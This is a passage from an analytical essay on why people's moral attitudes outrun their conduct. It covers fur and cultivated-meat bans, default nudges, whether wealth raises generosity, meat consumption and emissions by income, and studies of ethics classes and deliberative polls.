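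The bans also take almost nothing away from consumers. When Texas passed its law, companies made so little cultivated meat that it had no effect on the market, scientists told The Texas Tribune (2025). One company was selling salmon to a single sushi restaurant in Austin. Legislators would find it harder to pass or renew such a ban once many of their constituents bought the product every week. The bans are therefore weak evidence about what people would choose at price parity, but they could delay that choice.

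### Laws against fur farms

More than 20 members of the European Union have banned fur farming, wholly or in part, or regulated it strictly, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency*. These laws require almost no sacrifice from most Europeans, because they have other warm coats and few of them would have bought a mink one.

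Bulgaria's parliament voted unanimously in November 2026 to ban breeding animals for fur (Fakti.bg, *Parliament bans the breeding of animals for fur*). The ban cost even producers little, because the country's last fur farm, with room for about 130,000 mink, had closed at the start of 2025 (Fakti.bg, *Ban on Fur Farms Goes to Second Reading*). The bill's sponsor wanted to stop foreign producers from moving in. The law exempts fur from hunting and from animals raised for meat, so it does not restrict the more popular ways of killing animals.

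Elsewhere the industry had been shrinking before the laws were passed, and by the time many parliaments voted, few farmers were left to object. A campaigner's article in The Brussels Times, *The real cost of fur*, cites the economist Griffin Carpenter's estimates that over about a decade the number of fur farms in the European Union fell by 73% and their sales revenue by 92%. Earlier bans caused some of that decline, and disease and falling demand in other parts of the world caused much of the rest.

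Bans are harder to pass where fur farmers remain. Denmark, Finland, Greece and Spain reportedly oppose a Union-wide ban on economic grounds, and the European Commission is leaning towards welfare rules instead, although more than 1.5 million people signed a petition for a ban. Romania's parliament voted in 2024 to close its fur farms from January 2027, but a group of legislators now wants to repeal the law before it takes effect. Their bill's sponsor told reporters that she loves animals but that investments and employees are at stake, according to Cotidianul's *Bulgaria interzice creșterea și uciderea animalelor pentru blană*. The most important exception is Poland, which was the Union's largest producer but still passed a ban in 2025, giving farmers until the end of 2033 (Rzeczpospolita's *Najdroższe futra świata wracają do Europy*).

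Voters can also reject a measure that would barely affect their own lives. In November 2024, on the same ballot as the slaughterhouse measure, Denver's voters rejected a ban on selling new fur products, with a little over 40% in favor. Hardly any of them can have been planning to buy a fur coat. Those who voted no may have worried about the shops and hat makers that would lose business, or disliked being told what they could wear.

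There is still demand for fur among people who can afford it. In July 2026 the European Union lifted a ban on importing Russian sable, three months after imposing it as a sanction, because Italy and Greece objected. A sable coat can cost hundreds of thousands of euros, according to The Insider's *EU cancels ban on Russian sable fur*. People who buy one could easily afford any substitute, but they want real sable partly because it is rare.

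If meat followed the same course, substitutes would shrink the industry first, and parliaments would then close what was left. That would be good for the animals, though it would require little moral effort from anyone. But meat producers have far more customers and political influence than mink farmers ever had, and the cultivated-meat bans show that some will act before substitutes shrink their industry.

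### How much of the gap each cost explains

The experiments with real choices can be compared by how much each change multiplied the odds that a person would act well. Because the acts and the people differ across experiments, only large differences are meaningful.

| What changed | Share acting well before | Share after | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor offered to match gifts to charity | 1.8% | 2.2% | 1.2 |
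| A cafeteria served two vegetarian dishes in four instead of one | 19% | 27% | 1.6 |
| A supplier made green electricity the default | 7% | 69% | 29 |
| A conference made the vegetarian lunch the default | 2% | 87% | About 330 |

Lowering the price changed behavior much less than it would have to for the hopeful reading to be right. Making donations cheaper brought in few new donors, and most people would not take a substitute for beef even at half the price. Removing effort changed behavior far more, and could close most of the gap for a single decision. But Carol makes decisions about food several times a day, in a shop where nobody chooses for her, so a default at her children's school would affect only some of what her family eats.

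Better taste should also help, but we can't say how much until more products pass a fair test. The social drawbacks of refusing meat are even harder to study, because researchers can't change a person's friends the way they can make a burger free.

The large effect of defaults suggests that few of the people who moved were attached to the harm. It doesn't show that they had latent good values, since most of them would have stayed with the worse option just as calmly. The effect also suggests that if good alternatives took little money or effort, much would depend on who chose the defaults and what those people cared about.

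## What people do when they become richer

Abundance would also leave people with far more to spend. Greater wealth could make Carol more generous, because she would run out of things she badly wanted for herself. But she could also do more harm, since people have tended to eat more meat and burn more fuel as they got richer.

### The argument from diminishing returns

*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, makes the hopeful argument that a person who gets rich enough will eventually value giving away another dollar more than keeping it, even if she cares only a little about other people. Her wants for herself are soon satisfied, so a tenth winter coat adds little. Her wish to help others is satisfied much more slowly, because the thousandth hungry child needs a meal as badly as the first.

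Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this with a quasilinear utility function, in which the satisfaction from spending on oneself levels off, while the satisfaction from spending on others rises in a straight line. Here is an example:

satisfaction = ln(*c*) + *x* / 100,000

Here *c* is what Carol spends on herself and *x* is what she spends on others, both in dollars a year. Another dollar for herself adds about 1/*c*, which shrinks as *c* grows, and another dollar for others always adds 1/100,000. She therefore keeps everything until she is spending $100,000 a year on herself, and gives away every dollar after that.

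| Carol's income | Spent on herself | Given to others | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 | 0% |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| $10 million | $100,000 | $9.9 million | 99% |

Carol's values are the same in every row. Someone who observed her only at $50,000 could not tell her from a person who cared about nobody else.

If her concern for others were a hundred times weaker, she would keep the first $10 million instead of the first $100,000. With an income of $1 billion, she would again give away 99%. Forethought thinks that advanced AI could make the people who decide how society uses its resources millions or even billions of times richer than anyone reading the essay. At that level of wealth, they would spend most of their money on others even if they cared about them only faintly.

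### Wants that keep growing

Moorhouse and MacAskill have doubts about the argument themselves. They expect people to spend a larger share of resources on others in future, but they don't think there is a strong case that this share will be more than half. The argument implies that a huge fortune will go to the desire that levels off most slowly, which may be selfish. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more happy copies of herself or shrines to her own image.

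Suppose Carol has one want of this kind, which is to outdo a rival, and that *s* is what she spends on it:

satisfaction = ln(*c*) + *s* / 50,000 + *x* / 100,000

With $10 million, she now spends $50,000 on ordinary comforts and the other $9.95 million on outdoing her rival. She gives nothing to others, though she cares about them exactly as much as before. However rich she became, she would spend any extra money on the rivalry, because a dollar spent on it always brings her twice as much satisfaction as a dollar given away.

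Altruistic wants can level off too. If Carol gives mainly for the warm feeling it brings, her second million may add much less to that feeling than her first. We can represent this by using a logarithm for both kinds of spending:

satisfaction = ln(*c*) + 0.05 × ln(*x*)

With this formula she gives about 5% of her income whether she has $50,000 or $10 million. So the hopeful conclusion depends on people wanting to do good in proportion to how much good there is to do. In the experiments on matched donations, donors hardly responded to how much their money achieved, which suggests that many people don't want this.

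Even altruistic wants that have no limit may be misguided. A billionaire who sincerely wants to help could spend a fortune spreading a religion or an ideology that makes people's lives worse. Forethought adds that people who reflected carefully on what is good might still reach the wrong answer, or different answers.

### What billionaires give

Billionaires are the nearest thing we have to a test of the argument, since none of them lacks a coat. Forethought estimates that they give about $50 billion a year. It compares this with what their wealth would earn at an assumed return of 5% after inflation:

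$16 trillion × 5% = $800 billion

$50 billion / $800 billion ≈ 6%

The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million in assets gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. Forethought assumes that billionaires also gave around a quarter of the $190 billion.

Billionaires have recently earned more than the assumed return. *Forbes* estimated their combined wealth at $14.2 trillion in 2024 and $16.1 trillion in 2025. Gifts of $50 billion would be less than 3% of that $1.9 trillion increase. Some of the increase came from new billionaires, and share prices don't rise so fast every year, but 6% does not seem too low an estimate of the share of their gains that billionaires give away.

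Billionaires look more generous if we compare their gifts with their total spending, including gifts, rather than with their income. Suppose a billionaire earns $500 million from his investments in a year, gives away $30 million, spends $70 million on himself and reinvests the rest. His gifts are 6% of his income but 30% of his spending. Forethought guesses that for billionaires in general, gifts are between 20% and 50% of spending.

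Whether we should fault people for reinvesting their money depends on what happens to it later. Warren Buffett built his fortune for decades before he began giving most of it away in 2006, and by then he could give far more than if he had started young. In 2010 he, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates launched the Giving Pledge, whose signers promise to give away most of their wealth during their lives or in their wills.

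Many signers of the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have been slow to do so. In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank that campaigns against extreme wealth, reported that 32 of the 57 Americans who signed in the first year were still billionaires, and that their combined wealth had grown by 166% after inflation. It also reported that eight of the 22 American signers who had died had kept the promise. Donors often give to their own foundations, which American law requires to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year.

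Bequests would raise the 6%, though probably not by enough to rescue the argument. Suppose that 2% of billionaires' wealth passes to others through death each year, and that a quarter of it goes to charity:

$16 trillion × 2% × 25% = $80 billion

These assumptions are generous, since *Giving USA 2025* puts charitable bequests by all Americans at about $46 billion. Adding $80 billion to the $50 billion that billionaires give while alive would bring the total to about 16% of their assumed income.

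Americans give about 1.8% of their disposable income to charity. Billionaires have thousands of times as much money and seem to give a share that is a few times larger. This fits the formula with two logarithms much better than the one in which Carol gives away 99%. But a billionaire's fortune is often a controlling stake in a company, and he may keep it because he enjoys running the company or having power. He would then have a selfish want that does not level off.

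### Whether richer people are more generous

Billionaires are too few and too unusual to settle how income affects generosity. Psychologists and economists have mostly compared ordinary people with higher and lower incomes.

In an influential 2010 paper, the psychologist Paul Piff and colleagues suggested that wealth makes people meaner. In four studies, people of lower social class gave more points to a stranger, thought people should donate a larger share of their salaries, trusted a partner with more, and were more willing to help a lab mate who had arrived late. The researchers argued that people with little money have to rely on one another and so pay more attention to other people's needs.

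Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) note in *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* that these studies were small, with 81 to 155 participants each. In large national surveys, they found that people of higher social class were more likely to volunteer and to donate to charity, and donated a higher percentage of their income.

Their surveys also help explain a well-known claim that the poor give a larger share of their income than the rich. Among Americans who gave anything in 2007, households with an average income of about $10,500 gave 4.3%, and those with an average of about $158,000 gave 2.1%. But these figures leave out households that gave nothing, which are more common among the poor. Suppose that 20% of the poor households and 70% of the rich ones gave something:

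Poor: 20% × 4.3% ≈ 0.9%

Rich: 70% × 2.1% ≈ 1.5%

Rich households would then give a larger share of their income on average, even though the typical poor donor gives a larger share than the typical rich donor.

Attempts to replicate Piff's findings have mostly failed. In *Having less, giving more?*, Stamos and colleagues (2020) ran two larger studies, one closely modeled on Piff's first, and found no evidence that lower-class people were more generous. Piff and colleagues also reported in 2012 that drivers of expensive cars in California were more likely to break traffic rules. *Social status and unethical behavior* describes two replications of the 2012 field studies, neither of which found that higher-status people behaved worse.

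Wu and colleagues combined 471 studies with 2.3 million participants in *Social class and prosociality* (2025). People of higher class were slightly more helpful and generous, but the correlation was only 0.065, which means class accounts for about 0.4% of the variation in how helpful and generous people were. The correlation was also 0.065 when other people could see what participants did, but only 0.016 when they could not. Richer people may therefore be generous partly to improve their reputation, although few studies made this comparison.

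The correlation was about twice as strong for acts that required people to give something up as for stated intentions. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, takes this to mean that richer and poorer people differ mainly in what they can afford. Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke (2026), in *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior*, reanalyzed 245 of the studies and found a similar pattern. The correlation was 0.12 when helping cost money and people did not meet the person they helped, as with donations to charity. It was about 0.02 when they dealt with that person directly, whether or not helping cost money. Piff may therefore have been partly right that people with less money feel more obliged to help someone in front of them.

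People can also give time as well as money. PsyPost's *People with higher socioeconomic status are more charitable with their money* reports an experiment in which people of higher status were more willing than others to give up money but less willing to give up time. If Carol became rich, she might find it easy to write a check but still have no free evenings.

It is unclear whether inequality affects how generous richer people are. Stéphane Côté and colleagues reported in 2015 that richer Americans were less generous only where inequality was high, but a later study, *Higher income individuals are more generous when local economic inequality is high*, had the opposite result.

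### The misdelivered envelopes

People may exaggerate their giving in surveys, and in laboratories they know someone is watching. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop avoided both problems in *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (2021) by putting letters addressed to someone else in the mailboxes of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. Average wealth was about €2.5 million for the rich households and about €27,000 for the poor ones.

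Each envelope was thin enough to see through. It held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson, Joost, and either €5 or €20, as a banknote or as a bank transfer card that only Joost could use. The household only had to drop the envelope into a public mailbox.

| Contents of the envelope | Returned by rich households | Returned by poor households |
|---|---|---|
| A transfer card that only Joost could use | 86% | 48% |
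| A banknote | 77% | 28% |

Need explains part of the difference. A banknote in the envelope reduced returns more among poor households, and they returned fewer envelopes the longer it had been since payday, whereas the date made no difference to the rich. After allowing for this and for the distance to the nearest mailbox, Andreoni and colleagues still found that rich households were 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card. In an earlier working paper, *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, they concluded more cautiously that rich and poor had the same social preferences once they accounted for the pressures of poverty.

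Andreoni and colleagues also offered another set of households €20 each for posting a letter. Poor households posted 60% of these letters, a higher share than poor households had returned to Joost for nothing. Rich households posted 69%, a lower share than rich households had returned to Joost. We would expect this if €20 means little to someone with €2.5 million, and it supports one part of the argument, that selfish wants level off.

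But returning the envelope took only about three minutes, so the experiment can't show whether rich people would make a large sacrifice. And like all comparisons of rich and poor people, it can't show what one person would do after becoming richer, because the rich households also differed from the poor ones in education and social position.

### What people do with a windfall

Studies of people who suddenly receive money are closer to Carol's case. J-PAL's *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* describes a randomized trial in which low-income people in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month. Their spending rose by $310 a month, mainly on housing, food and cars. This fits the formula in which Carol keeps everything until she has enough, since the recipients still had urgent needs of their own.

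In one experiment, 200 people each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors and spent most of it on things that benefited others. The researchers asked half to post their spending on Twitter and the other half to keep it private. *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* reports that the two groups were about equally generous, so concern for reputation seems to explain little of the result.

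According to Big Think, the $10,000 gift was worth about 10% of a year's income to recipients in the richer countries and 125% to those in the poorer ones. Both groups spent similar amounts on others, but those in the richer countries gave more to charity. One recipient gave away the whole sum in twenty $500 grants for local projects such as a mural and a food stand for homeless people.

These results are more encouraging than the figures for billionaires, but the recipients had to spend everything within three months. Billionaires can leave their money invested, and they mostly do. The recipients gave 17% to charity, which is close to the lower end of Forethought's guess for the share of billionaires' spending that goes to charity. So the two groups may differ less in generosity than in whether they could save.

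The size of a windfall also seems to affect how people divide it. In *Hyper-altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes*, 516 people decided before a lottery what share of a prize of €5, €100 or €1,000 they would donate if they won. They promised more money as the prize grew, but a smaller share of it. At €5 the most common choice was to give everything, while at €1,000 almost nobody did and the average share promised was about 20%.

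The formula with the straight line instead predicts that someone who still has urgent wants will keep the whole prize, and someone who has satisfied them will give it all away. But most people split the money, as if following a rule about what is fair or decent. If people who become rich keep to such a rule, their gifts will grow with their wealth, but they will never come close to giving 99%.

### Meat and income

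Getting richer also lets people buy more products that cause harm, such as meat. Between 1961 and 2022, the world's meat production grew about fivefold, while its population grew about 2.5-fold. In China, the meat supply rose from less than 4 kilograms per person in 1961 to more than 60. Hundreds of millions of people there escaped poverty during those years, and meat was one of the first things they bought more of. Income isn't the only influence. Indians are much richer than they used to be, but they still eat very little meat for religious and cultural reasons.

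Meat consumption per person tends to level off in rich countries. Clare Whitton and colleagues studied 35 countries from 2000 to 2019 and found that consumption rose with average income up to about $40,000, then stopped rising. But they found a clear fall in only three countries, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland. In the United Kingdom, Cristina Stewart and colleagues found that consumption fell by about 17% in the decade to 2019, from 104 grams a day to 86. In Germany, it fell from about 61 kilograms a year in 2018 to about 52 in 2023, then rose slightly in 2024.

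Part of the explanation is that meat has diminishing returns. Once Carol eats chicken every day, a raise will not make her want it twice a day. This stops consumption from rising but leaves it high.

Something else must explain the declines, and concern for animals seems to be a fairly small part of it. When Roni Neff and colleagues surveyed Americans who had cut down on meat, the most common reasons were cost and health, well ahead of animal welfare and the environment. Greater wealth would remove cost as a reason.

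People can eat less meat by weight but more animals. The British ate less red and processed meat but slightly more poultry. A beef animal yields roughly 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken less than 2, so a family that replaces 10 kilograms of beef with chicken eats about a twenty-fifth of a cow less and five or six more chickens. This is better for the climate and the family's health, but probably worse for animals, given how farms treat broiler chickens.

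### Emissions and income

People's greenhouse gas emissions rise with their income. The economist Lucas Chancel estimated that in 2019 the richest tenth of the world's people caused 48% of emissions and the poorest half caused 12%. His estimates include emissions from people's investments as well as from what they consume. Moser and Kleinhückelkotten also found that emissions rise with income among Germans.

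A country can cut its emissions while getting richer. By 2023, the European Union's net emissions were 37% lower than in 1990, although its economy was about two-thirds larger. Moving factories abroad accounts for some of that decline, but most came from cleaner power stations, more efficient industry and government policies. These changes reduced the harm from each kilowatt-hour without requiring people to use less electricity.

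Flying has no clean substitute. Stefan Gössling and Andreas Humpe estimated that 1% of the world's population caused half the emissions from commercial air travel in 2018, and that only about one person in nine flew that year. If billions more people could afford to fly, emissions would rise steeply unless aircraft fuel became much cleaner.

### Whether wealth and cheapness push the same way

Wealth and cheapness have the same effect when a person chooses between a better and a worse version of the same thing. In California, the typical shopper would pay an extra 11 cents for a dozen cage-free eggs that actually cost $1.06 more. If her satisfaction from spending on herself follows the logarithm, then doubling her income doubles what she would pay, even if she cares no more about hens than before:

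$1.06 / $0.11 ≈ 10

She would switch if she became about ten times richer, or if the price difference fell to 11 cents while her income stayed the same. Of the evidence on wealth, this calculation best supports the hopeful reading, because it requires neither a perfect substitute nor any change in her values. However, it assumes that only money holds her back, and people who turn down plant-based burgers at half the price of beef have other reasons.

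In charity, only wealth can narrow the gap between what people say is right and what they do, and it seems to narrow it a little. Richer people give more money and perhaps a slightly larger share of their income, but far less than we would expect given that each extra dollar is worth less to them.

Wealth and cheapness push in opposite directions when richer people consume more of the harmful product. Suppose that people in a poor country get richer and buy 50% more meat and substitutes together. A substitute that cost no more than meat would have to win a third of those purchases just to keep the amount of animal meat where it was:

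1.5 × (1 − ⅓) = 1

If it replaced only a quarter of animal meat, the rough estimate for Carol's town, people would still eat about 12% more animal meat than before. In Carol's town, where meat consumption has leveled off, replacing a quarter would reduce animal meat consumption by 25%. Most of the people who will become richer in the next few decades live in countries where meat consumption is still rising.

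## What reflection does to attitudes and behavior

Reflection could change what Carol cares about, while lower prices and higher incomes would only make it easier for her to act well. A forecast based on reflective endorsement depends on where her thinking would lead. Philosophers have tried to define the kind of thinking that should count, and researchers have studied what happens to people's opinions and purchases when they do a little of that thinking.

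### Whose approval counts

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a drug addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug, but he also wants not to want it, and he wants this second desire to determine what he does. Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire, which is similar to Sen's idea of a preference about one's preferences.

Second-order desires can rest on mistakes too. Carol might wish to lose her taste for chicken only because she has read something false about its effects on health. So other philosophers have asked what a better-informed version of a person would want for that person. In a 1986 paper, Peter Railton imagined a traveler, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realize that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew, he would want his ignorant self to want water instead.

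A person should treat the better version of herself as an adviser, whom she shouldn't always copy. Michael Smith described a squash player so angry after a bad loss that he would hit his opponent if he went near him. A perfectly rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands, but would advise the angry man to leave the court. Similarly, an ideal Carol might live happily on lentils but advise the real Carol, who would give up lentils within a week, to buy chicken from a better farm. Smith expected all fully rational people to agree on what to do in a given situation, whereas Railton thought a person's good depended on what she was like.

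In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea from one person to everybody. He proposed that a superintelligent AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would act on these wishes mainly where people's wishes agreed.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had been inclined to accept this kind of view, objects that the many ways to idealize a person give different answers. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most altruists who read it into egoists. Should an altruist's ideal self have read it? She would call its effect brainwashing before reading it and insight afterwards. Her present attitudes may be confused or may not address the question. To consult her ideal self's attitudes, she must already know which self is ideal. A rule that ignores her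 attitudes needs some other basis for its authority over her. Carlsmith concludes that she has to choose for herself how far to trust any process of idealization.

What Carol would endorse on reflection therefore depends on how she reflects. She might reach one view after a month of reading philosophy and another after a month of working on a chicken farm. But researchers can still measure how a particular kind of reflection, such as a philosophy class, affects people.

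### An hour on the ethics of eating meat

In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020), Peter Singer, a philosopher known for advocating vegetarianism, and Bradford Cokelet expected students to buy less meat after a class on the arguments against eating it. Eric Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change.

Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels, which argues that the pleasure of eating meat doesn't justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from farms. The other group did the same with an article by Peter Singer on giving to charity and a film about hunger.

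In an anonymous questionnaire about a week later, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues also obtained campus receipts for 495 students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. The meat group's purchases of meat meals fell by about one in eight and showed no sign of recovering over the following weeks.

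One reason for caution is that chance did not fully determine which students joined which group, especially in the second term. Another is that the groups did not differ when the researchers gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant with attractive vegan dishes, and 10% of each group chose a meal without meat. But only a third of the students used the vouchers, so this test could have missed an effect nearly as large as the one in the receipts. The psychologist Nina Strohminger told Scientific American that she could not rule out some unknown difference between the groups, and that if the effect was real, another nudge might reverse it.

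Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer then repeated the study with 730 students. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023) reports that agreement rose from 37% before the class to 54% after. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it hardly changed among 226 students who had not taken the courses. The receipts came from only 113 of the students in the class, and the comparison group was not randomized. Still, the researchers had registered their main tests in advance, and the result matched that of the first study.

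Hardly any student became a vegetarian. In the second study, Schwitzgebel and his colleagues estimated from the receipts that about 4% of the students were vegetarian before the class, and they found no clear converts afterwards. By the usual measure, then, the attitude-behavior gap got wider:

Before the class: 37% − 4% = 33 points

After the class: 54% − 4% = 50 points

Yet the average student was buying less meat. The gap between the share of people who condemn a practice and the share who have given it up leaves out those who have only cut down, so it can grow even while people's conduct improves.

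After the class, students who condemned factory-farmed meat still bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for the other students. Even among those who had said they would eat factory-farmed meat at most once a week for the next month, the figure was 32%.

### What moved the students

If reflection means weighing arguments, we need to know whether arguments caused the change. In the second study, half the discussion groups watched the film, which made no difference to students' opinions. Meat purchases of all sizes fell from 30% to 21% among those who saw it and from 30% to 25% among those who did not, but the samples were too small to show that the film caused the larger drop. Watching was optional, and only one student left the room. Others later said they had closed their eyes for part of the film, a small case of strategic ignorance.

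Other students' behavior may have mattered more. At the end of each session, the teacher left the room and students could pledge anonymously not to eat factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. About 39% pledged, but the share ranged from 5% in one group to 79% in another. In one room a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, and others seemed to follow. Schwitzgebel told Scientific American that he suspected social influence had the most effect and rational argument the least, while his two colleagues thought reason might have mattered more than he did.

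In the first study, all the teachers of the meat sessions were vegetarians, which might have made a meatless diet look more normal. In the second study most were not, and their students cut down on meat by about as much. So the effect doesn't require a vegetarian teacher, though classmates may still have influenced the students.

An experiment at Occidental College used facts instead of moral philosophy. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante had students in some economics classes hear a one-hour talk on how meat affects the climate and their health. In the first results, as Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe them, meat fell from about 58% of meals to 54%, then climbed back by the end of the year. But in a longer follow-up published in 2023, Jalil and his colleagues reported that the treated group was still eating less meat after three years, by five to six percentage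 points, so a single talk can apparently have a small, lasting effect.

### Other attempts to persuade people

These classes did better than most efforts to change what people eat. Seth Ariel Green, Benny Smith and Maya Mathur pooled 41 randomized studies of ways to reduce consumption of meat and other animal products. They included only studies that had reasonably large groups and measured what people ate or bought at least a day after the intervention began. The average effect was 0.07 standard deviations.

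To see how small that is, suppose people eat ten meals with meat a week on average, with a standard deviation of four. The effect would then be:

0.07 × 4 ≈ 0.3 meals a week

That is a little over one meal a month, or about 3% of the meat meals. The effect was probably not zero, but Green, Smith and Mathur call a meaningful reduction an "unsolved problem". Attempts to reduce only red and processed meat had an average effect of 0.25, according to Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn’t Easy*. But people in those studies may have switched to chicken and fish, which would probably harm more animals.

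Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, praises the openness of the analysis but severely criticizes its methods. He objects, among other things, that it excludes small studies, uses guesswork to calculate some effects, and doesn't seriously check the original studies for bias. The exact average is therefore uncertain.

An earlier review, *Interventions to reduce meat consumption by appealing to animal welfare* (Mathur, Peacock and colleagues, 2021), had found a larger effect. People who saw an appeal about animals were about 22% more likely than others to eat little meat, or to say that they did or would. Many studies in that review measured only intentions, or asked people soon after the appeal what they had eaten. The later review left out most such studies, and the effect nearly disappeared. Moral appeals seem to change what people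 say they will eat much more than what they eat.

Arguments for giving to charity have had mixed results. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) looked at two older data sets on students' gifts to student charities and found no overall sign that ethics classes made students more generous. In later experiments with Christopher McVey and Joshua May, he found that people gave more after reading a story about a child helped by charity, but not detectably more after reading a philosophical argument alone.

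Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman then held a contest for an argument that would persuade people to donate. In the winning entry, Singer and Matthew Lindauer ask readers to compare the cost of preventing a stranger's child from going blind with what they would pay to save their own child's sight. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of a $10 bonus and decided in advance how much of it to donate. Those who read the winning argument promised about $4, while those who read something unrelated promised about $2.60. In a separate experiment published in 2020, Lindauer, Singer and several psychologists found that an argument for helping distant strangers raised donations about as much as a photograph of a child in need.

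So a good argument can increase a small donation from money that people have not yet received. None of these experiments tested whether people later gave more of their own money. Arguments for larger sacrifices can even put people off. In the first Riverside study, students who had read Singer's case against luxuries were less willing to say they would avoid spending large sums on luxuries than students who had read about meat. They may have resented the demand, or understood for the first time how much they would have to give up.

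### Deliberation about climate and energy

A deliberative poll gives people longer to think. Organizers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing material, bring them together to question experts and talk in small groups, and survey them again. The views people hold afterward are closer to reflective endorsement than those formed in a class with one assigned reading, because participants hear several sides.

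Eight power companies in Texas held deliberative polls between 1996 and 1998. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2021, nearly 1,000 Americans discussed climate and energy in an online deliberative poll that Stanford University helped to run. Their opinions on most of the policies in the survey moved towards doing more about climate change.

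It is harder to find out what people do after such a weekend. When American power companies offered customers renewable electricity at extra cost, usually only 1% or 2% signed up. Most of those customers had not deliberated, so the low figure doesn't show that the Texans were insincere, only that very few people may volunteer to pay for something the public approves of. The Texas legislature used the results in 1999 to require power companies to add renewable energy, which spread the cost over everybody, as a ban on caged eggs does.

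Some effects of deliberation have lasted. In 2019, about 500 American voters spent a weekend in Dallas discussing five issues, including the environment. A year later, James Fishkin and his colleagues found that the participants differed from a control group in whom they supported and whether they voted. The researchers attributed this to greater interest in politics. This is good evidence that deliberation can change how people vote, but much weaker evidence that any change in their views on the environment lasted. The study did not track what participants bought or how they traveled.

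Longer deliberation does not necessarily lead people to the most demanding conclusion, because when they think a reform through, they also consider what they would lose. The 108 members of Climate Assembly UK, who met over six weekends in 2020, supported taxes that increase as people fly more often and farther, and a voluntary cut of 20% to 40% in how much meat and dairy people eat. Similarly, support for closing slaughterhouses seemed to fall when Rethink Priorities asked people for their reasons.

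### People who reflect for a living

Professors of ethics have thought about moral questions for years. If long reflection improves conduct, they should behave better than their colleagues.

In a study published in 2014, Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed several hundred American professors. Of the ethicists, 60% rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. But 37% of the ethicists said their last evening meal had included such meat, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy. That difference could have been due to chance.

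According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, ethicists also did no better than their peers at giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails or keeping in touch with their mothers. They stole no fewer library books and left no less litter at conferences. Ethicists in 1930s Germany were no less likely than other professors to join the Nazi party.

Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner asked 417 professors in German-speaking countries similar questions and again found that ethicists generally behaved no better. The exception was vegetarianism, where ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly and also reported eating less of it.

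One explanation is that people aim to be about as good as those around them. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that an ethicist may change her mind about meat but go on eating like her colleagues, while a student in a discussion group may discover that her classmates are readier to give up meat than she thought. They also mention that ethicists might have made all their changes as students, so someone who gave up veal at 20 would not show any further effect of reflection at 50. People may also become ethicists because they enjoy arguments, which doesn't necessarily make them more willing to act on the conclusions.

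The three comparisons below cover both opinion and conduct. For the students, conduct means the share of larger purchases that contained meat, and for the professors it means the share who ate mammal meat at their last evening meal.

| Comparison | Difference in the share who condemn eating meat | Difference in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| First Riverside class and its control group | 14 points | About 7 points |
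| Second Riverside class, before and after | 17 points | 9 points |
| American ethicists and professors outside philosophy | 41 points | 8 points, possibly chance |

The ratios are only rough because the measures differ, but opinion differs more than conduct in every row. The difference in opinion is largest for the people who have reflected longest, with no matching difference in what they eat.

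### Whether people want to become better

Reflection would change behavior more if people wanted to live up to the conclusions they reached. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. People were less interested in improving moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in becoming less anxious, more sociable or more productive.

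Most people think they are already fairly honest and kind, which could explain why they put less weight on moral improvement than on other changes. But the result held even after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how highly people rated themselves on each trait. Another possible explanation is that becoming less anxious would improve a person's own life, whereas becoming more compassionate might mainly benefit others and require some sacrifice. Sun and Goodwin also surveyed 958 friends, relatives and others who knew the participants well. This group put less weight on the participants' moral improvement too, so people are unlikely to feel much pressure from those close to them to become more moral.

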